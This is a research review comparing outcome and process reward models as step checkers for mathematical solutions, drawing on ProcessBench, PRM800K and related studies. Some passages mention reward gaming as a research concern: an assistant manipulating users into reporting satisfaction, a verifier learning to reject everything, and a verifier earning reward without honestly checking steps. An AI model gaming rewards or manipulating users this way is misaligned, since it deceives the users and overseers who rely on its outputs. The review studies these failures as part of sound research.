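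Most of the contested steps were probably correct steps in solutions that later failed. The group collected its training labels on problems where the model's majority vote was wrong, and it seems to have chosen the validation problems the same way. At three solutions per problem, the 162 solutions cover 54 problems, which is close to the 57 expected from an error rate of 22.3% on the 256 problems held out for validation. Most solutions to such problems fail, and the steps before the first mistake in a failed solution are contested.

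In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues repeat the comparison on the last step alone, which removes this problem because the ORM has by then read the whole solution. Both labels are "incorrect" if the final answer is wrong, and both are "correct" if everything is right. They differ only when a right answer follows a wrong step, which is the case of interest. The results are similar, with slightly higher agreement throughout, and the ORM again agrees more with the step labels. Uesato and colleagues infer that it tends to predict whether the whole solution is correct, not just its answer.

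This is better evidence than the 85%, but it rests on few cases. With 162 last steps, a gap of eight points would be a net difference of 13 solutions. The earlier objection also applies in reverse. A verifier that rejected every finished solution would agree more with the step labels too, because it would match the step label on all the trace errors and the final-answer label on none of them. An ORM could come close to this on problems that the model usually gets wrong, simply by predicting failure. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the ORM also rejected sound solutions with right answers, which an agreement rate doesn't report separately. The reranking result is less open to this objection, because approving or rejecting every solution can't help in choosing between them.

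*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) repeated the agreement test on two variants of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that its ORM agreed more with a PRM than with the final-answer rewards it was trained to predict. The pattern therefore extends beyond school arithmetic. But this test compared the ORM with another model, and two verifiers given the same text may miss the same errors.

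Harder problems could also make an ORM score correct steps too low, since even a sound prefix then has a low prefix value. In line with this, *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes ORMs as too pessimistic about intermediate steps. The 85% figure depends partly on how often this model succeeded at these problems.

Uesato and colleagues say their finding may depend on how hard it is for the verifier to work out the answer without the written reasoning, as well as on the rarity of lucky answers in arithmetic. A stronger verifier that can solve school problems on its own has less need to read the steps. The researchers also expected the two kinds of label to diverge more outside mathematics, where an undesirable step can help produce a well-rated outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

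One of the group's preliminary experiments used the ORM's scores on unfinished solutions. The system sampled 96 candidates for each next step and kept the one with the highest score, rather than ranking whole solutions. Final-answer error rose by about one percentage point with the PRM and three with the ORM. An ORM that estimated prefix value well should have suited this task, so its partial scores may have been poor even by the standard it was trained on. However, the group checked these results less carefully than its main ones, and attributed much of the increase in error to the model producing near-identical candidates.

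### Competition problems and 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues switched to MATH, which has 12,500 problems, and built their large verifiers from GPT-4. They kept the solution-writing model fixed and compared only the verifiers. For more training data, they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500.

Their step labels form a public dataset, PRM800K. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering cases such as a step that is valid but a poor idea. In ten rounds, the group ranked new solutions with its current best PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, since each contained at least one step that the PRM had scored incorrectly. It then retrained the PRM. This makes good use of expensive labelling, but only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct final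 answer. The selection mostly passed over right answers reached by wrong steps, so the dataset contains comparatively few examples of them for training a verifier.

Lightman and colleagues report that, when selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM became slightly worse as the number increased. Each extra solution may be a wrong one that the verifier overrates, and the ORM was evidently more vulnerable to this.

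This comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, over ten times as many as the PRM, and none of them were in PRM800K. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would not have been fair either, because nearly all of those solutions reach wrong answers. The group therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation.

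#### One dataset, three kinds of label

In the small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways. They used the large PRM in place of human readers and counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.

- Final-answer labels recorded whether the answer matched the reference.
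- Whole-solution labels recorded whether the large PRM accepted every step.
- Step labels recorded the large PRM's verdict on each step up to the first it rejected.

Verifiers trained on step labels selected correct answers most often at every dataset size. Verifiers trained on whole-solution labels came second, clearly ahead of those trained on final-answer labels.

Including whole-solution labels makes the experiment informative because it separates two weaknesses of final-answer labels. The first is that some final-answer labels are wrong about the reasoning, since a solution can reach the right answer by luck. Whole-solution labels remove these lucky answers from the solutions marked correct, but still give the verifier only one label per solution. The second weakness is that even an accurate label for a whole solution doesn't show where the solution failed. Step labels add the position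 of the first error. Each change improved selection, so both weaknesses matter. The second is serious on hard problems, because most solutions contain an error somewhere and a label that only marks them incorrect provides little information.

Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline because lucky answers, which are correct but reached through faulty reasoning, are arguably a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere. In practice, though, whole-solution labels take nearly as much reading as step labels, while labels from checking only the final answer take less work but count lucky answers as correct. The large PRM's mistakes also affect the experiment, since that model supplied two of the three kinds of label.

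#### Fresh exam questions

The group also tried the large verifiers on recent American exams: the Advanced Placement (AP) tests in three subjects, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. These exams came out after the pretraining data was collected. The verifiers chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM (%) | PRM (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
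| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The PRM led on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of its results on the AMC questions. The exams had few questions (ten percentage points on AP Calculus is four or five questions), but the results suggest that what the ORM learned from final answers on MATH carried over less well than what the PRM learned from steps.

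#### What the scores measure

All of these percentages describe the final answers of the selected solutions. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presents reward models as a way to detect logical mistakes, but its main graph also shows the share of selected solutions that reach the right answer. Better step checking could raise that share, and is the likely reason when a PRM scores higher, but the share does not measure step checking directly.

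The paper shows error finding directly only through a set of examples. In one, a solution divides 91 by 3 and gets 31, and the PRM catches the error. In another, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up the same. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour. It should count ten, because Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either. The PRM accepts this step. The examples give no error rate and no comparison with the ORM.

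### How far the studies conflict

The two studies disagree about final answers. With reranking, the PRM of Uesato and colleagues had a final-answer error only 0.7 percentage points below the ORM's, while the gap in the large-scale experiment of Lightman and colleagues was 5.8 points. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of step data. Their small-scale curves suggest that a small number of step-labelled solutions works about as well as a large number with final-answer labels, and that step labels become more effective than final-answer labels as their number grows. The figures fit this explanation. Uesato and colleagues had over 400 solutions for the ORM for each one that the PRM's annotators read. Lightman and colleagues had a ratio nearer 16, and about 80 times as many step labels.

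Difficulty probably matters too. The DeepMind solutions averaged about six steps, so when a final answer was wrong, the error could be in only a few places. Solutions to MATH problems are longer, and fewer of them reach the right answer. Lucky answers may also have harmed the OpenAI ORM more, given how much the small-scale verifiers gained when the large PRM removed them from the labels. Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. The DeepMind PRM also began as a copy of the ORM and got only brief extra training, so it may have stayed close to the ORM, which is another reason to expect a small gap.

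The two studies conflict much less on step checking. Uesato and colleagues had people read the selected solutions and found that an ORM could greatly reduce the share with hidden errors on easy problems. Lightman and colleagues did not count hidden errors, so their ORM's weaker selection on harder problems does not show how well it judged steps. Their PRM800K dataset contained the human labels needed to measure this, but they published no step-level accuracy for either verifier.

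## Verifiers trained on final answers, scored step by step

Researchers can use ProcessBench to measure directly how well ORMs and PRMs find errors. Zhang and colleagues made the closest comparison, giving both kinds of test to two 72-billion-parameter verifiers from the same model family. These were Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM that gives a complete solution a single score, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the group's own PRM.

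### Nearly equal at selection, far apart on errors

The two verifiers perform almost equally well in best-of-8 selection. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets. On average, the ORM picked a solution with the right answer for 68.9% of problems and the PRM for 69.3%. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the figures were 70.8% and 70.7%. But on ProcessBench, the ORM had an F1 of 38.9 and the PRM had 78.3.

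The ORM doesn't score individual steps, so Zhang and colleagues turned each solution of *N* steps into *N* inputs, presumably by cutting it off after each step, and had the ORM score each input separately.

| Problems | ORM: errors located (%) | ORM: sound solutions passed (%) | PRM: errors located (%) | PRM: sound solutions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.1 | 46.1 | 78.7 | 97.9 |
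| MATH | 39.7 | 58.1 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.1 | 56.6 | 67.9 | 82.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 18.8 | 50.2 | 64.8 | 78.8 |

The ORM wrongly reported an error in more than half of the flawless grade-school solutions, perhaps because it had learned from complete solutions and an unfinished one resembles a failure to answer the question. Some of the gap between the two verifiers may therefore come from the way the test presented the steps. They also had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The comparison still shows that two verifiers can be equally good at selection while one is far better at finding errors.

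The ORM still did much better than random guessing. If every solution had six steps, a verifier that flagged a random step in half of them would locate about 8% of the errors, whereas the ORM located 41% on the GSM8K problems. It also beat seven of the ten smaller PRMs, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of considerable ability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at least six of those seven PRMs had also learned their step scores from final answers, and all seven had about a ninth of the ORM's parameters or fewer. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs whose labels came from people or models reading the steps scored 56.5 and 73.5, well above the ORM.

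### Why best-of-N scores mislead

Best-of-N selection often leaves little room for one verifier to beat another. On GSM8K, majority voting among eight solutions gave the right answer for 96.7% of problems, and at least one of the eight was right for 98.1%, so a perfect verifier could gain only 1.4 points over voting. Across all seven test sets, the verifiers in the study scored between 61.6% and 69.3% on selection, while their F1 on ProcessBench ranged from 26.6 to 78.3.

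A verifier can also score worse on selection because it checks steps well. Suppose one candidate solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a single subtle error. An ORM that ranks the first higher is marked correct. A PRM that detects the invalid step but misses the subtle error ranks the second higher and is marked wrong, although it found one more error than the ORM. Members of the Qwen team read a sample of solutions with right answers and found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. The penalty for strictness is therefore likely to be largest on hard problems, where a reader most needs help with the steps.

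Zhang and colleagues tested a PRM on a task where step checking might matter more, guiding a solution as it is written. A model proposed eight candidates for each next step, and the PRM kept the highest-scoring one. The resulting solutions had the right answer 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% when the ORM chose among eight finished solutions. The group points out that always taking the best-looking step may not lead to the right answer, and that a model of prefix value could suit search better. So this test also rewards predicting the final answer, and a verifier can do well at it without judging validity.

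### Scores in the middle of a response

The usual way of training reward models may explain the ORM's trouble with unfinished solutions. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, studied reward models for general chat responses, which learn from pairs in which a person or a model has preferred one response to the other. The standard loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{w})-r(x,y^{l})\big),$$

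where *x* is the prompt, *y*ʷ the preferred response, *y*ˡ the other one, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss uses only the scores at the last token of each response, so it places no direct constraint on the scores before that.

Nikulkov trained seven such models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on pairs of responses held out from training. They picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time when given whole responses, but 48% to 60% of the time when given only the first half of each. Guessing would give 50%.

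The proposed remedy adds two terms to the loss. Write *r*ₖ for the score after token *k*, and *K* for the last token:

$$L_{\text{LA}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k-\text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{sm}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-\text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

The first term pulls every earlier score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a fixed target, so the earlier score moves towards the later one. Because an average minimises squared error, the ideal score partway through a response is the average final score of the responses that could follow. This is the prefix value again, except that the model's own final score replaces the final-answer label.

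At 32 billion parameters, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on whole responses stayed at about 93.5%. The benefit varied a good deal with size. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. (The paper's abstract describes a rise from 50% to 88.9%, which compares a typical small model before the change with the largest one after it.)

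The near-chance results apply to models trained only at the last token. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues trained their ORMs at every token, so that training directly encouraged meaningful scores partway through a solution.

Picking the better of two half-finished responses is also a different skill from checking a step. Nikulkov notes that the scores measure the expected outcome after continuation, not the quality of the prefix. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers because the later numbers are correct. The recovery is reasonable for a forecast of the final score, but every prefix from the 10 onwards still contains the error.

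A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on general preferences with the new loss, picked the better half-finished response 84.7% of the time but scored only 23.7 on ProcessBench. The same kind of model trained on mathematical solutions with final-answer labels scored 44.9. Training on final answers in mathematics, the subject ProcessBench covers, therefore led to better step checking than training on general preferences. Nikulkov reports that 44.9 was the best score among the compared methods that use no step labels.

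### Two reports on implicit PRMs

One of those other methods was the implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues, which derives step scores from a ratio of two models' probabilities. In Nikulkov's tests, the best implicit PRM, also built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same mathematical data, scored 43.2. Zhang and colleagues had reported only 31.2 and 31.3 for two versions of EurusPRM, a 7-billion-parameter implicit PRM.

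The two studies tested different models and probably also used different rules to turn scores into verdicts. An implicit PRM's step scores are sums of logarithms, so they have no natural cut-off such as 0.5. For each model, Nikulkov tried several rules, such as the difference between successive scores, or their ratio after converting each score to a value between 0 and 1. He then used the rule and threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, EurusPRM rejected between 56% and 82% of the sound solutions, depending on the version and the problem set, which may simply be due to a badly placed cut-off. Neither study ran the other's models, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point difference comes from the models rather than the rules.

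Some variation in scores between papers is normal, even for the same weights. Zhang and colleagues measured 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports 70.5.

Nikulkov's procedure also makes the GSM8K results look better than they would on fresh problems, because it uses the same problems to choose the threshold and to test it. On the other three sets, the model with the new loss averages 36.9 and the best implicit PRM averages 33.6. But an implicit PRM without the second model's probabilities averages 37.8, so the order of these methods is unsettled. All of them score far below the PRM trained on human step labels, which averages 52.5 on those three sets, though that PRM started from a model specialised in mathematics.

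### Reading errors from a falling score

Several of these rules look for a fall in the score instead of a low score. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, had already used this idea to produce step labels automatically. They trained an ORM on GSM8K with the final-answer label as the target at every step, and then computed the relative change

$$\Delta_t=\frac{f_{t+1}-f_t}{f_t},$$

where *f*ₜ is the ORM's score after step *t*. If the score loses at least half its value in one step, the method labels that step and everything after it incorrect.

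A relative rule avoids one of the problems with prefix value. On a hard problem, a sound solution may score near 0.3 throughout. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject it at the first step, but the relative rule passes it because the score never drops. If an error lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, the relative change is −0.63 and the rule flags the step. The rule still misses errors that hardly affect the outcome, such as a lost minus sign that the model usually corrects later.

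The method did well in the paper's test of error detection. At the chosen threshold of −0.5, its precision (the share of flagged cases that were real errors) was 0.85 and its recall (the share of errors it caught) was 0.90. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 across thresholds from −0.5 to −0.9. ProcessBench defines F1 differently, so we can't compare these results with ProcessBench scores.

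The errors were also of an easy kind. Lu and colleagues took solutions written by a Llama 2 model, extracted the equations, and had a program check whether the two sides were equal. This check catches 3 × 2 = 7 but misses the face-mask solution's claim that a day contains two days, because 6 × 2 is 12. The problems came from the GSM8K training set, which the ORM had learned from. The results therefore show that an ORM's score often drops at an arithmetic slip in a familiar kind of problem, but the study did not test invalid deductions or misused concepts.

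A new verifier trained only on the labels chose a right answer from five solutions slightly less often than the ORM did (71.4% against 74.1% for one of the three models that wrote solutions). Training the ORM further on the labels improved it only a little, by 0.2 to 1.1 points on GSM8K. The labels' main advantage is that they take less compute to produce. Labelling a MATH solution meant processing about 270 tokens, compared with over 21,000 for labels based on sampled continuations.

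### Monte Carlo labels against human ones

Monte Carlo step labels are made from those sampled continuations and also require only final answers. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two kinds of label that come from reading the steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each of four sources: 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, the same solutions labelled by a 72-billion-parameter language model, 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K, and Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with Monte Carlo labels.

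| Source of step labels | Samples | Best-of-8 (%) | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human readers | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels scored 16 points higher on ProcessBench than the group's own Monte Carlo version, but one point lower in selection. It used less than a third as many samples. A developer who looked only at the selection results would have chosen the Monte Carlo labels. None of the four PRMs did as well in selection as majority voting, which needs no verifier and scored 66.2%.

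The 16-point gap overstates the effect of the labels, because the human-labelled solutions came from a different model. Comparing the Monte Carlo and judge labels is fairer because they cover the same solutions, and the gap there is 6.4 points. That gap varies greatly with difficulty, with the Monte Carlo labels 13 points better on GSM8K and 16 points worse on Omni-MATH.

The PRM trained on the group's Monte Carlo labels passed 91% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 41% of the sound OlympiadBench ones. The PRM trained on human labels passed 95% and 87% respectively, although all its training problems came from MATH. This is the pattern to expect if the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution tracks the validity of the steps well in school arithmetic but not on olympiad problems, where the model often fails even from a sound start.

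But rejecting sound work can't be the whole explanation. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd passed at least 93% of the sound solutions in every set, but located only 4% of the errors in Omni-MATH. The study doesn't establish why the two Monte Carlo datasets led to opposite faults on hard problems, with one PRM too strict and the other too lenient.

Using 3 million samples, the Qwen team also varied how many continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring more successes made both selection and error finding worse, so the most lenient rule, which requires only one, worked best. That rule labels many wrong steps as correct because the model can recover from them, but the stricter rules presumably did more harm by labeling correct steps as wrong on hard problems.

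#### Cheaper labels from the same answers

A newer method uses the model's probabilities instead of continuations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) scores a step by how much it raises the log-probability a language model gives to the right answer, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. Trained on the same 80,000 solutions, a PRM scored 34.6 on ProcessBench with these labels, 27.7 with Monte Carlo labels, and 36.8 with both. Another table in the paper lists 39.5 for the new labels. They took 16% as long to produce as the Monte Carlo labels.

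The wrong answers were essential. When Lee and colleagues rewarded steps only for making the right answer more likely, the F1 fell to 15.5. But the method still defines a good step by its effect on the answer, so, like a Monte Carlo label, it would probably score the second line of the face-mask solution as good, because that line already states the number 12. Lee and colleagues also used the thresholds that gave the best F1 on each benchmark, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat too high.

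### Low scores on the last step

If a PRM's step scores are really predictions about the answer, they should often be lowest where the answer appears. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight solutions per problem from their 7-billion-parameter model. The lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses for four public PRMs: the two versions of EurusPRM, the original Math-Shepherd PRM and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. The proportion was much lower for the group's own PRMs.

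This affects selection because the usual ways of combining step scores, the product and the minimum, depend heavily on the lowest score. If the final step has the lowest score, the PRM is in effect judging the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from checking the process to checking the outcome, and attribute it to tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection.

The training labels are another possible explanation, at least for Math-Shepherd and EurusPRM, which learned from final answers. Once a solution has stated its answer, every continuation ends in that answer, so the Monte Carlo label of the last step is the same as the final-answer label. A last step with a wrong answer is therefore always labeled incorrect, while an earlier wrong step may be labeled correct because some continuation still reaches the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a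 step's score as the probability of a correct final answer. A verifier that met this definition perfectly would often give its lowest score to the last step of a failed solution, even without any drift.

#### Consensus filtering

The Qwen team's remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps a solution in the training set only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agree on where the error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions were kept. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Selection results hardly differed among the three PRMs.

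The filtered labels did no better than the judge's labels alone, so most of the improvement in accuracy may come from the judge. Filtering did reach this accuracy with less than half the data, and it let the group benefit from a larger dataset. The released PRMs, which scored 73.5 and 78.3, both used filtered labels. But consensus filtering can't show that final answers are enough to train a verifier to check steps, because the judge evaluates every step and its verdicts determine which labels are kept.

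After filtering, PRMs trained on correct-or-incorrect labels did clearly better on both tests than PRMs trained on the share of successful continuations. Before filtering, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.6 for a valid step on a hard problem blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn.

### Learning where the error is

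The simplest way to get step scores without continuations is to copy the final-answer label to every step, but this mislabels the correct steps in failed solutions. *FreePRM* (2025) copies the labels but adds a third output, called the buffer probability, which the model can use when the final answer doesn't determine whether a step is correct. It also gives extra weight to the last step because it is the most closely tied to the outcome.

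Other methods don't fix a label for each step and only require the combined step scores to match the final-answer label. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* combines the scores with a function that emphasises low ones, such as the geometric mean, and compares the result with this label. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.86 but the geometric mean is 0.60. Training can therefore account for a wrong answer by giving one step a very low score instead of lowering all ten.

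*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* builds a similar idea into the structure of the verifier. At every point, the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For each step *t* the verifier estimates a break probability αₜ, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, that it resolves an earlier error. The probability *p*ₜ that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

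$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t,\qquad p_0=1.$$

In an invented example, three steps have break probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and each has a repair probability of 0.1. The probability of validity is 0.95 after the first step, 0.10 after the second and about 0.19 after the third, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the verifier reports the second step as the first error. Training applies the final-answer label only to the last probability, but the formula links that probability to the earlier steps, so the label influences them too.

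The paper compares this design with a value model trained to predict the final-answer label at every step. Both use a 4-billion-parameter base model. The selection results are averages over six models generating solutions to MATH problems, with 8 to 128 solutions per problem.

| Verifier | Labels | Best-of-N (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | Final answers at every step | 73.9 | 37.6 |
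| Ordinary PRM | Human step labels | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Break and repair | Final answers only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Break and repair | Human step labels only | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| Break and repair | Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

The third row is the strongest evidence so far that a verifier can learn to locate errors from final answers. The break-and-repair verifier, trained without any step labels, matched an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels (a fifth of PRM800K) and beat the value model by almost 19 points. A likely reason for the gap is that the value model has to give low scores to the correct early steps of every failed solution, while the break-and-repair verifier can explain the failure by a single break. Over many solutions, the breaks that best explain the outcomes should tend to be real errors.

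The final-answer labels came from a dataset whose makers had ranked the solutions with a reward model and kept the clearest cases, which removes some of the right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Plain answer matching might therefore work less well. The ranking probably didn't bring in step labels indirectly, because the reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the same ORM that scored 38.9 on ProcessBench. The 56.2 is also a single result, from an experiment that removed parts of the full method to see what each contributed.

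Adding human step labels to the final answers raised the F1 for step checking by 9.6 points but again barely improved best-of-N selection, which rose by only 0.2. The value model and the ordinary PRM also show the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found, by a wider margin. Part of that margin may come from the scoring rule, since the study ranked solutions by the score of the last step, which suits a value model.

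Better error finding didn't reliably help in reinforcement learning either. The researchers used each verifier's step scores as rewards on problems where every sampled solution had failed. With the ordinary PRM, the model averaged 59.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, slightly below its 59.2% before training. With the value model, it reached 62.9%, about the same as training on final answers alone (63.0%). Only the full break-and-repair verifier clearly improved on final-answer training, reaching 65.4%.

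A generative verifier could in principle learn the same skill by writing out its checks. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the verifier reasons about a solution, then writes a verdict on each step and finally on the whole solution. Only the final verdict earns a reward, but the step verdicts serve as step labels after training. The paper argues that this favours honest checking whenever predicting the outcome depends on tracking whether the steps are valid. That condition may fail on problems the verifier can solve by itself, because it could earn the full reward by comparing its own answer with the solution's, whatever it had written about the steps.

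## Reasoning models as step checkers

Some of the best step checkers are models that were never trained as verifiers. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, to write a long chain of reasoning before it responds. It does the same when a user gives it a problem and a solution and asks for the first wrong step. In the first ProcessBench results, from late 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 and its small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists these scores beside those of several open models.

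| Model | Long reasoning? | Errors located, Omni-MATH (%) | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 24.1 | 92.5 | 49.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 59.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 71.1 | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 71.7 | 80.9 | 83.5 |

We can't tell what caused the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained either model. It may have trained o1-mini on step labels, which it had collected in large numbers for its 2023 study. The open models are more informative. The three with 32 billion parameters belong to the same family, and the two that reason at length located more than twice as many Omni-MATH errors as the one that doesn't. But one of those two, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, learned to reason by imitating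 DeepSeek-R1's written output, without reinforcement learning of its own, so a model can also learn much of this skill from examples.

Newer models don't always score higher. In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reported 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude-4.7-Opus, both below o1-mini. The two models may have used little extended reasoning to check the solutions, as the name "Instruct" suggests for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.6 on an easier test, so its score isn't directly comparable.

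### Practice at solving problems

Feng and colleagues tested whether practice at solving problems causes the improvement by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded right final answers and gave no feedback on reasoning steps. The model's ProcessBench scores rose along with its accuracy. On the GSM8K and MATH problems, the scores climbed steeply in the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more gradually.

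The group plots these results as curves and gives no scores from before and after training. It also has no comparison run with a different reward, so the early rise could come from the model learning to give its verdict in the required form. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions and may fail the test for that reason alone. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. After fine-tuning on only 1,000 written checks, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model gained more than 70 points on the two harder ProcessBench sets, and far fewer of its checks ended without a readable verdict.

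Feng and colleagues also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. According to the counts in the paper, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. Part of each difference must come from difficulty, since hard problems are harder both to solve and to check. Still, the 69% figure shows that DeepSeek-R1 can often check a solution without knowing the right answer.

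In another experiment, the models saw their own solution to the problem while they checked someone else's. This raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 45.1 to 63.9 (the paper gives its unaided score as 49.3 elsewhere), but QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than without their solutions, probably because they already worked through the problem during the check. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved a lot on GSM8K but only from 35.7 to 37.4 on Omni-MATH, presumably because its own solutions to those problems were often wrong. Part of reasoning models' advantage at step checking may therefore come from working out the problem first.

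However, more training on solving problems doesn't always make a model better at checking steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* used the same set of problems to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model that already follows instructions, and its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the training hardly made the model a better solver either. It improved on one competition and got worse on another.

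### Practice at judging whole solutions

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a generator, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which comments on each step, labels it correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution. The verifier earns 1 point if its overall verdict matches the final-answer label and up to 0.8 points for format, which includes commenting on every step. The reward doesn't depend on whether the step verdicts are right. Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything, so the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer correct solutions.

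The trained verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. The paper gives no score for the verifier's base model, though the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 32.6. The paper's controlled comparison uses a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, for which a program can label every step. A small verifier rewarded only for its overall verdicts also got better at judging steps. It kept improving when the generator trained alongside it and levelled off when the generator stayed fixed. The task is close to the best case for transfer, since a wrong letter at any step nearly always makes the final string wrong.

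*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest causal test on ProcessBench. The researchers trained two 4-billion-parameter models on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set and rewarded them only for judging the final answer correctly. They tested both models before and after training on ProcessBench and two recent competitions.

| Model and training | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
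|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| The same, after practice at solving | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| The same, after practice at judging | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| The same, after practice at judging | 80.8 | 54.6 | 85.2 |

Step checking improved by 13.9 and 24.9 points, while problem solving changed little. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model solved more of the competition problems than the trained 4-billion-parameter model, but scored only 80.3 on ProcessBench, so better problem solving is unlikely to explain the gains in step checking. As in other studies, selection barely improved, with the thinking model's best-of-8 accuracy rising from 72.8% to 73.3%.

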